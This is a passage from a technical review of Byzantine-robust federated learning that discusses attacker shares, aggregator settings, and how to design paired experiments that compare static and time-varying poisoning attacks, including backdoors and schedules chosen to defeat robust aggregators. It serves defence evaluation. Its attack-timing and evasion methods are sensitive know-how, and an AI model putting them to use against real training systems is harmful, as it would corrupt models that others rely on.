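The limit in step 3 works because the loss is smooth, so when the model moves a distance $s$, an honest gradient changes by at most $Ls$ for some constant $L$. A limit of $2Ls$ therefore leaves honest reports unchanged, at least when clients don't compress them. Suppose $L = 1$ and the model has moved by 0.1. Even if all ten sampled clients are malicious and each sends a vector of length 1,000, an aggregator whose output is never longer than its longest input shifts $g$ by at most 0.2. The limit shrinks as the model settles and takes smaller steps.

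The occasional full round removes errors that have built up in $g$, so it needs an honest majority. With 20 compromised clients out of 100 and an aggregator that tolerates 40%, a group of 50 is always safe, because even if it included all 20 attackers, they would make up exactly 40% of it.

Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the method converges even if the server samples only one client in ordinary rounds. Frequent malicious majorities lower the permitted learning rate but do not prevent convergence. When clients' data differ, an error proportional to $\zeta^2/\rho$ remains, where $\zeta$ measures the disagreement between honest gradients. To limit the amount of computation, $\rho$ should be about one over the number of records per client. With 1,000 records each, dividing by $\rho$ multiplies the error by 1,000. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) criticise this weakness in *Byzantine-Robust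 Federated Learning*.

In the experiment described above, clipping restored convergence to the exact solution, and the method needed less computation than training with all 20 clients in every round. For neural networks, where this kind of gradient estimate works poorly, Malinovsky and colleagues instead clipped each client's momentum relative to the previous round's aggregate. This version has no convergence proof. On MNIST with unevenly divided data, both aggregators they tested failed under the shift-back attack without clipping. Under the other attacks, training with clipping did at least as well as training without it.

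### Setting the assumed number of attackers

Rules such as the trimmed mean and Krum need an assumed number of attackers, $\hat f$, but sampling makes the true number vary from round to round. A common choice is the average number per round. For example, *SWB-DM* (2026) sets $\hat f = \lfloor n\beta \rfloor$ for Krum and a related rule, where $n$ is the number of clients sampled and $\beta$ is the malicious fraction of the whole population, on the grounds that a server can't know the true number in each round. But in the example with 20 compromised clients out of 100 and a sample of 10, this gives $\hat f = 2$, which the true number exceeds in 32% of rounds. A server could choose a higher value without knowing the true number in each round.

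Allouah and colleagues calculate how high. They want the true number to stay at or below $\hat f$ in all $T$ rounds, with a chance of failure of at most $\epsilon$. Unless the server samples everyone, it is enough that

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(T/\epsilon)}{D(\hat f/n,\; M/N)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} ,$$

with $\hat f/n$ between $M/N$ and one half. The function $D$ measures how far the assumed share lies above the population's share. A small sample needs a wide margin, and a very small one has no valid setting at all. With 10 clients sampled, for example, $\hat f$ can't exceed 4, and the true number does so in 2.5% of rounds.

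In one of their experiments, 15 of 150 clients were malicious and training lasted 500 rounds. For 99% confidence, they calculated a minimum sample of 26 clients and set $\hat f = 11$, although a sample of 26 contains only 2.6 attackers on average. The formula is conservative, since exact hypergeometric probabilities show that $\hat f = 9$ would already achieve 99%. A trimmed mean would then average eight values per parameter, compared with four at $\hat f = 11$.

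Sampling more clients than the minimum allows a smaller margin, though with diminishing returns. For 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, the minimum sample for a 500-round run is 57 clients. Sampling more than 186 improves the error bound by a constant factor at most. Samples below the theoretical minimum may work in practice. With 30 malicious clients out of 150, training on FEMNIST failed only when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, about half the minimum.

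The cost of a wrong setting is very uneven. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, by Chen, Zhang and Huang, proves that if $\hat f$ is lower than the true number $f$, the error can be arbitrarily large. If it is equal or higher, the best achievable robustness constant is of the order of

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f} .$$

With 16 clients and 4 attackers, this is 0.5 for $\hat f = 4$ and 1.4 for $\hat f = 7$. Overestimating the number of attackers hurts because the rule then discards more honest values.

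The test used CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, all taking part in every round, and aggregated their updates with a trimmed mean. The malicious clients sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two ways of dividing the data.

| Assumed number $\hat f$ | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, moderately uneven data | 4 attackers, very uneven data | 4 attackers, moderately uneven data |
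|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 76.8 | 11.5 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 54.6 | 74.2 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 76.9 | 49.8 | 73.5 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 75.0 | 43.7 | 72.5 |

With moderately uneven data and four attackers, the server lost 50 points when it assumed one attacker too few, but less than two when it assumed three too many. Overestimating did more harm with very uneven data, where a server that assumed seven attackers lost 22 points when there were none. The server that assumed four scored higher with four attackers (54.6) than with none (48.5). This may be because trimming removed mostly noise when there were attackers, but removed honest values when there were none.

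The number of attackers was constant throughout each run, so these figures don't show what happens when it exceeds $\hat f$ only in occasional rounds. The losses from underestimating it would probably be smaller then, especially if the server also clipped the updates. But Shift-back shows that the losses can still be severe if the attackers poison only in those rounds.

### Attacker shares in deployed systems

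All these examples assume that at least a tenth of the clients are malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) argued that such shares are unrealistic for large systems. Attack papers at the time typically assumed 20% to 50%. For an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only tamper with a client's data and 0.01% for those who control what it sends. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised devices. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones. At their price of about $25 per device, these would cost about $2.5 million, not including the work of breaking into them.

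At such shares, a malicious majority practically never occurs. If the server samples 50 clients and 0.01% of the population is compromised, 99.5% of rounds contain no attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues say this is why even plain averaging reached high accuracy in their experiments. At 0.01%, they report a loss of about 2 points on FEMNIST in their results section but 10 in their introduction.

Two details weaken the case for plain averaging. First, the paper reports the best accuracy that the model reached in any round, but it also reports that a single selected attacker stopped all further learning. With 50 clients per round, the first attacker appears after 200 rounds on average, so the best accuracy may date from before the attack. Second, the paper mentions that production systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round, in which case 39% of rounds would include an attacker.

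The evidence for robust aggregators is stronger. With 1% of clients compromised, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. With 0.1% compromised, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean withstood 5,000 rounds of continuous attack. These experiments tested only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, so they don't establish whether the aggregators also resist backdoors.

Large populations also limit how a single client can adapt its attack. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) observes that a server drawing a few thousand clients from hundreds of millions will rarely select the same one twice. The client then has little chance to adjust between rounds, and the server can't build a useful history of it. An attacker with many devices can still coordinate them across rounds.

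Collaborations between banks or hospitals have at most about 100 clients, which usually all take part in every round. Without sampling, the attacker share stays the same from round to round, for example at 10% if one bank among ten is hacked. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this kind of attack unlikely because the participants are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally.

Some later work adopted their limits, including *BadSampler* (2024), whose attack is designed to work within them. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates what an attack would cost if the attacker could register fake clients, which Shejwalkar and colleagues had ruled out by assuming that the service verifies its users. It assumes that a fake client costs $1 and a compromised one $100. Adding 850 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones costs $850, gives a malicious share of 20%, and lowered accuracy by 7.5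 points under norm bounding. Compromising 170 real clients, a share of 5%, costs $17,000 and lowered it by 3 points. The prices are assumptions, but the comparison shows how much a realistic share depends on whether the server can keep fake clients out.

None of these works reports a static or dynamic attack observed on a production system. Their attacker shares are estimates or assumptions. The absence of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy may be unable to tell that it would have reached 85% without an attack.

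## How to design a fair comparison

To measure the effect of changing the attack over time, an experiment should vary only the schedule, meaning which compromised clients attack in which rounds. Most of the published comparisons described so far also changed the number of active attackers, the aggregator's settings or what the attacker knew.

### Paired runs

A fair comparison uses pairs of runs, one with a static attacker and one with a dynamic attacker, that share:

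- the division of the data among clients and the initial model;
- the clients that the server samples in each round;
- the compromised clients;
- the base attack and its strength.

The two models diverge after the first round in which the schedules differ, and from then on the honest updates differ too, which is part of the effect under study.

A shared random number generator can break the pairing between the static and dynamic runs without anyone noticing. If the attacker and the server draw from the same generator, a dynamic attacker that makes a random choice each round shifts every later draw, so the server samples different clients in the two runs. A researcher can prevent this by using a separate generator for each purpose, or by drawing and saving the client samples and the attack schedule before training.

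A client that pauses its attack has to send an honest update, so every compromised client needs its own data. A static attacker's clients never send honest updates, so the global model loses the benefit of their data and also receives poisoned updates. An extra run without the compromised clients shows how much the missing data matter on their own.

### Three ways to match the attackers

A static attacker has the same number of active clients in every round, while a dynamic attacker's number can vary. Suppose 8 of 20 clients are compromised, and each of the 8 tosses a coin every round to decide whether to attack. Three static attackers would be reasonable comparisons for this dynamic attacker.

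| Match | Static attackers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same cap | 8 | Does an attacker with 8 clients gain or lose by using them only some of the time? |
| Same average share | 4 | Does the timing of a given number of poisoned updates matter? |
| Same share in the worst round | 7 or 8 | How much of the harm of a constant attack can occasional rounds at the same share do? |

The cap and the worst round can differ because all eight clients attack together in one round out of 256 on average. In a run of 200 rounds, there is a 46% chance that this never happens, and the worst round then usually has seven attackers.

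Matching the attacks by their maximum number of attackers can lead to the opposite conclusion from matching them by their average number. Suppose that accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% with 8 static attackers, 76% with 4 static attackers and 73% with the dynamic ones. The dynamic attack then does 13 points less harm than the static attack with the same maximum (8), but 3 points more than the static attack with the same average (4). Both results are correct, but a researcher who ran only one static attack would report only one of them. The experiments by Karakulev and colleagues, with 4 or 8 static attackers and up to 9 dynamic ones, don't allow an exact match of any kind.

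For identity switching, the three matches coincide if the number of active attackers stays constant. But the attacker compromises more clients over time. If it draws 4 of the 20 clients at random every 20 rounds, it will have controlled about 18 different clients after 200 rounds. A report should therefore give both the number of clients active as attackers at once and the number ever compromised.

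### A design for 20 clients

In the following design, 8 of the 20 clients are compromised, training lasts 200 rounds, and every client takes part in every round. With full participation, the fraction of clients attacking in each round is exactly what the schedule prescribes. *Blades*, a benchmark suite for attacks and defences (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), also used full participation, because random sampling could select a majority of malicious clients, which most defences assume won't happen.

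| Arm | Aggregator | Active attackers per round | Poisoned updates in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No attack, undefended | mean | 0 | 0 |
| B. No attack, defended | robust | 0 | 0 |
| C. Static at the cap, undefended | mean | 8 | 1,600 |
| D. Static at the cap | robust | 8 | 1,600 |
| E. Static at the average | robust | 4 | 800 |
| F. Random schedule | robust | 0 to 8, average 4 | 800 |
| G. Optimised schedule | robust | 0 to 8, average 4 | 800 |

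Comparing A with B shows how much the robust rule lowers accuracy when nobody attacks, and comparing A with C confirms that the attack is harmful. The effect of timing is the difference between E and either F or G, since all three have the same amount of poison. Comparing D with G shows whether well-timed attacks can do as much harm as a constant attack with twice as many poisoned updates.

In arm F, each compromised client attacks in 100 rounds, drawn at random in advance, so every run has exactly 800 attacks rather than only on average. In arm E, the researcher draws the four attackers at random from the eight for each repeat, because some clients hold more useful data than others.

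Arm G requires a search. The attacker can spend its 800 poisoned updates on 8 clients for 100 rounds, 5 clients for 160 rounds or 4 clients for all 200. A small search could try seven schedules:

- all eight clients in the first 100 rounds, in the last 100, in alternate rounds, or in alternating blocks of ten rounds;
- five clients in the first 160 rounds or the last 160;
- four clients in every round, which is arm E.

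The researcher should choose the attack schedule on one set of random seeds and test it on another. If seven schedules were equally harmful and results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the schedule that looked worst on the first set would seem about 2.7 points more harmful than it was. The researcher should also report the measure used to choose the schedule, since choosing for low final accuracy will tend to favour attacks near the end of training.

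The static attacks must do moderate harm, or the comparison may not show a difference. If arm E already reduces accuracy to random guessing, no schedule can do worse, and if D does no harm, F and G probably won't either. For example, *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that STAT-OPT had no effect even on plain averaging when less than 5% of clients were malicious, in a test with a language model trained on posts from the website Stack Overflow. Experimenters can find a suitable attack strength with a few pilot runs.

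### Other choices that affect the result

**Aggregator settings.** The simplest policy is to set the assumed number of attackers to 8 in every arm. A second series can give the aggregator the true number in each round. Comparing the two shows how much harm a wrong setting does. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* calls rules that receive such information "informed". No real server would know the true number in every round, so a ranking of defences shouldn't mix informed rules with uninformed ones.

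**Memory.** The tests should include at least one aggregation rule that uses history and one that doesn't, and should specify how the history is used. Li, Ngai and colleagues found that momentum consistently helped against ALIE on CIFAR-10 when each client kept its own. When the server applied momentum to the combined update, it helped little with 10% malicious clients and lowered accuracy in other cases. It also makes sense to vary the length of the attack's on and off periods. Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ averages over about ten rounds, so blocks of 2 and 50 rounds would test periods shorter and longer than that.

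The static and dynamic attackers being compared should have the same knowledge, and the report should list what they know. Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) that access to honest clients' updates is unrealistic. A malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest client before computing its own update, and might then miss the deadline. An attacker that times its attack by the model's accuracy also needs its own test data.

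Attacks and defences should get the same number of trials to find good settings. Khan and colleagues show how much a tailored attack can change the results for FLDetector, a filter that predicts each client's next update. In their attack, each malicious client computes this prediction and adds a disturbance about as large as the usual prediction error. FLDetector had identified every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under an ordinary attack, but it missed some under the tailored attack in all but one of the settings tested. Defences also need tuning because they may require new settings when a researcher tests them on another dataset or training algorithm.

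If the static attack starts in round 1 and the dynamic one in round 100, the difference between their results mixes the effect of starting late with the effect of pausing. Both attacks should start and end in the same rounds, followed by some attack-free rounds to measure recovery.

**Data.** Results depend on how the data is divided among clients, as well as on how uneven the split is. Khan and colleagues compared a Dirichlet split with one that groups clients with similar mixes of classes. At the most uneven setting of each, a trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST reached 86% and 84% accuracy without an attack. Under STAT-OPT, accuracy fell to 59% with the Dirichlet split but only to 75% with the groups.

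The amount of training in a round depends on the algorithm. In federated SGD, each client sends a single gradient per round. In the Federated Averaging experiments by Li, Ngai and colleagues, each client took 20 training steps per round, so a ten-round pause in the attack gave honest clients 200 steps to repair the model instead of ten. They found that sign flipping hardly affected any defence on Fashion-MNIST under federated SGD, even with 30% malicious clients, but defeated four of the six defences under Federated Averaging with 15%. When there are many clients and they are sampled at random, the researcher should save the list of sampled clients and reuse it in every arm.

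### Measures for attacks that change

The following accuracies, in per cent, are invented. One attacker is active throughout, while the other attacks only in rounds 21 to 60.

| Round | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 62 | 70 | 74 | 77 | 79 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 82 |
| Steady attack | 48 | 59 | 66 | 70 | 73 | 75 | 76 | 77 | 78 | 78 |
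| Burst | 50 | 62 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 45 | 68 | 76 | 78 |

Both attacks end with an accuracy of 78%, although the burst made the model useless for about 40 rounds. Other measures reveal the difference:

| Measure | Steady attack | Burst |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Best accuracy during training | 78% | 78% |
| Worst accuracy after round 20 | 66% | 10% |
| Largest gap to the run without an attack | 4 points | 69 points |
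| Average accuracy loss | 3.7 points | 31.1 points |
| Recovery time after the attack ends | does not apply | 40 rounds |

The average accuracy loss over $T$ readings is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_t^{\text{clean}} - a_t^{\text{attack}}\right),$$

where $a_t^{\text{clean}}$ and $a_t^{\text{attack}}$ are the accuracies at reading $t$ of two runs that differ only in the attack. Worst accuracy needs a warm-up period, because every model is poor at the start. The largest gap avoids this problem by comparing the two runs at the same point in training.

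Recovery time here is the number of rounds until accuracy returns to within 5 points of the clean run and stays there. If a model hasn't recovered when training ends, researchers should report that and keep the run in the average, because leaving it out would make recovery look faster than it was.

The right measure depends on how people use the model. If a hospital group installs only the finished model, the comparison should use final accuracy. If a phone keyboard receives each new version during training, the average loss and the largest gap matter more. For backdoors, evaluators should measure the attack success rate at fixed times after the attack ends, such as 10, 50 and 100 rounds later, and compare it with the rate for the same triggers on a clean model.

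Chen and colleagues recommend averaging both the success rate and the accuracy over the last 10% of rounds and reporting the standard deviation of each (which they call variance). This is better than a single reading because a backdoor's success can fluctuate a lot. It still wouldn't reveal the burst in the example, since the two attacks differ by only a point or two over the last ten rounds.

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* measures "attack impact" as the absolute difference between test accuracy with and without an attack. Under this definition, an attack that raises accuracy by 2 points looks as harmful as one that lowers it by 2. A signed difference would distinguish the two cases.

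None of these measures works if the model is tested too rarely. The sample ByzFL configuration from González and colleagues trains for 800 steps and tests the model every 50, so a 40-round collapse could begin and end between two tests.

### Repeats and intervals

A single pair of runs can't separate the effect of the schedule from luck. Each repeat should use a new seed for the data split, the initial model, the compromised clients and any random schedule, with all arms sharing that seed. The statistic to report is the difference within each pair. Here are five invented pairs, with accuracies in per cent:

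| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 70.2 | 66.1 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Dynamic | 68.1 | 64.5 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| Difference | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.52, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is $2.1 \pm 2.78 \times 0.52/\sqrt{5}$, or 1.5 to 2.7 points. If the same ten results came from unrelated runs, the interval would be −1.4 to 5.6, too wide to tell which attack was worse. Pairing narrows the interval because some seeds give easier training problems than others, and pairing removes that variation. The benefit may be smaller in real experiments, since paired runs can diverge unpredictably once their schedules differ. With three seeds, the number in ByzFL's sample configuration, the paired interval would be twice as wide for the same standard deviation.

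Readings within one run aren't repeats, because each model builds on the previous one. The standard deviation that Chen and colleagues recommend therefore measures how steady an attack is within a run, not how much the result would change with another seed.

Some attacks either fail or destroy the model completely. An average accuracy of 45% could then mean that half of the runs ended at 10% and half at 80%, so the number of collapses is more informative than the average. Even if none of five runs collapses, the true probability of a collapse could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. With ten runs, this limit falls to 26%.

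Researchers should also publish the schedule. For 20 clients and 200 rounds, it is a table of 4,000 zeros and ones. Readers can then calculate the average share, the worst round, the longest pause and whether the attackers coordinated. If the attacker reacts to the model, the schedule differs between runs, so researchers need to publish both the rule and a record of what each client did.

### What critical studies have found

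Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and identified six weaknesses in how they were tested:

- about 30% relied on MNIST, which is so easy that many attacks hardly affect it;
- about half divided the data evenly among clients;
- about 40% used the slower federated SGD, which gives attackers more rounds in which to do harm;
- only 24% tested systems with very many clients;
- about 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping;
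- only 4% reported accuracy for individual clients.

None of the six deals with attacks that change between rounds, but *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* notes that researchers have tested most defences only against attacks that stay the same throughout training.

The review also shows why simple controls are worth including. Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model after training by estimating most of the honest clients' updates and requesting real ones for the rest. With 40 rounds of real updates, the repaired model reached about 76% accuracy. A new model trained for 40 rounds with only the honest clients reached about 80%.

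Chen and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a fixed number of attackers takes part in every round. If a server samples 10 of 100 clients, they calculate, an attacker needs to compromise 71 of them to have at least 4 in a given round with 99% probability. (That figure treats the draws as independent. The exact hypergeometric formula gives 69.)

They also calculate that an attack has only a 0.001% chance of continuing for five rounds in a row when the server samples 10% of clients. This is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times running. If an attacker controls 10 of the 100 clients, the sample includes at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and in all of five consecutive rounds 13% of the time. Sampling therefore restricts an attacker with one client much more than an attacker with several.

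In experiments by Chen and colleagues, six backdoor attacks looked almost uniformly strong under ideal conditions but gave uneven results under more realistic ones. At one of the proportions of attackers tested, a distributed backdoor trained on shopping records succeeded but also ruined the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The researchers attribute the change in results partly to irregular participation. But the two conditions also differed in how evenly the data were divided, how much computing each client could do and how reliable its connection was, so the results don't show how much of the change irregular participation caused. They also don't show how robust aggregators would fare, because the server used plain averaging throughout.

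Li, Ngai and colleagues ran about 1,500 trials and concluded that earlier studies may have overrated the robustness of defences. DnC was robust to 20% malicious clients in its original tests, which used federated SGD. Under Federated Averaging on Fashion-MNIST, it failed when 5% of clients flipped signs. SignGuard filters updates partly by their proportions of positive and negative signs, and an attack that kept these proportions normal got past it. Both results came from static attackers, so when a defence fails against a dynamic attack, the cause could be a weakness that a better static test would have found.

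When attackers combine methods, a fair comparison also tests each method alone. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that FreqFed, a filter based on clustering, withstood Neurotoxin and inner-product manipulation separately but failed when half of the attackers used one and half used the other. If attackers instead alternate between two methods from round to round, each method runs only half of the time, so the comparison also needs runs in which one method alternates with honest updates.

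### What benchmark frameworks can schedule

ByzFL has no built-in setting for when an attack takes place. Its sample configuration lists attacks, numbers of attackers and seeds, but no attack rounds. The source code fixes the attack's name, parameters and number of attackers when it creates the malicious clients, which all send the same vector in each round. The attack receives the honest updates each round but not the round number, so it can re-tune its strength, as the optimised attacks do, but a researcher has to write extra code to switch it on and off.

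If the number of attackers is zero, ByzFL returns no malicious updates, so the eight paused clients in the design above would disappear instead of behaving honestly, leaving only 12 of the 20 clients. To simulate a pause correctly, the researcher has to add eight honest clients with their own data. *Byzantine Client*, ByzFL's official documentation for this part of the program, notes that users can extend or modify the attacks.

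The examples in Blades, including the custom attack in its documentation, also use a fixed number of malicious clients and one type of attack per run. But Blades lets users insert their own code at set points in each round. One point is after local training, when the attacker can read the honest updates and replace those of the malicious clients. A short program could count rounds there and leave the updates unchanged whenever the attack is scheduled to pause.

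Two other frameworks support schedules directly. InteFL's *Attacks* describes a list whose entries each give a first round, a last round, an attack type and a way of selecting clients. Different types of attack may overlap. An attack that alternates ten rounds on and ten rounds off needs ten entries over 200 rounds. *FedXplore*, whose options appear in *Attack Functionality*, has settings for fixed attackers in every round, fixed attackers in random rounds, and new random attackers in every round. These cover static, intermittent and identity-switching attacks, though the framework offers only label flipping and sign flipping. The benchmark by Dao and colleagues also has several schedules for backdoors.

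None of these built-in schedules includes a search for the most harmful timing, so a test arm with optimised timing needs a separate program that tries different schedules and compares the results.

### The smallest adequate set of runs

This design would take too many runs for most papers that propose a single defence. With six robust rules, three datasets, two ways of dividing the data and ten seeds, the seven arms above would take 1,920 runs, compared with about 1,500 trials in the Blades study.

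A much smaller design can still isolate the effect of timing. It uses one dataset harder than MNIST, unevenly divided data, one memoryless rule, one history-using rule and five seeds:

| Runs | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Arms B, D, E and G | 4 arms × 2 rules × 5 seeds | 40 |
| Undefended averaging, with and without the attack | 2 arms × 1 seed | 2 |
| Search for the optimised schedule | 7 schedules × 2 rules × 2 other seeds | 28 |
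| Total | | 70 |

Arm E has the same average share of malicious clients as the optimised schedule. Arm D has the same cap, and also the same worst round if the optimised schedule ever uses all eight clients at once. The random schedule is the easiest arm to drop because it measures the effect of an unplanned attack, not how much harm timing can add.

Researchers can save more time by not repeating identical training. The sample configuration for Blades produces 12 runs, of which six have no malicious clients. Those six combine two aggregators with three attack labels, but the labels have no effect without malicious clients, so four of the runs are duplicates if all six use the same seed. If every attack starts after 100 clean rounds in a run of 200, the four main arms can also share the first half of training, which reduces the total for each rule and seed from 800 rounds to 500. For rules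 that use information from past rounds, the saved state must include the momentum or trust scores as well as the model.

Seventy runs support a conclusion about only one dataset and one base attack. If there is time for more, it is probably best to add a different base attack. Li, Ngai and colleagues found that ALIE and Min-Max did considerable damage under federated SGD but little under Federated Averaging, while the reverse was true of sign flipping, so a result for one attack may not hold for another.
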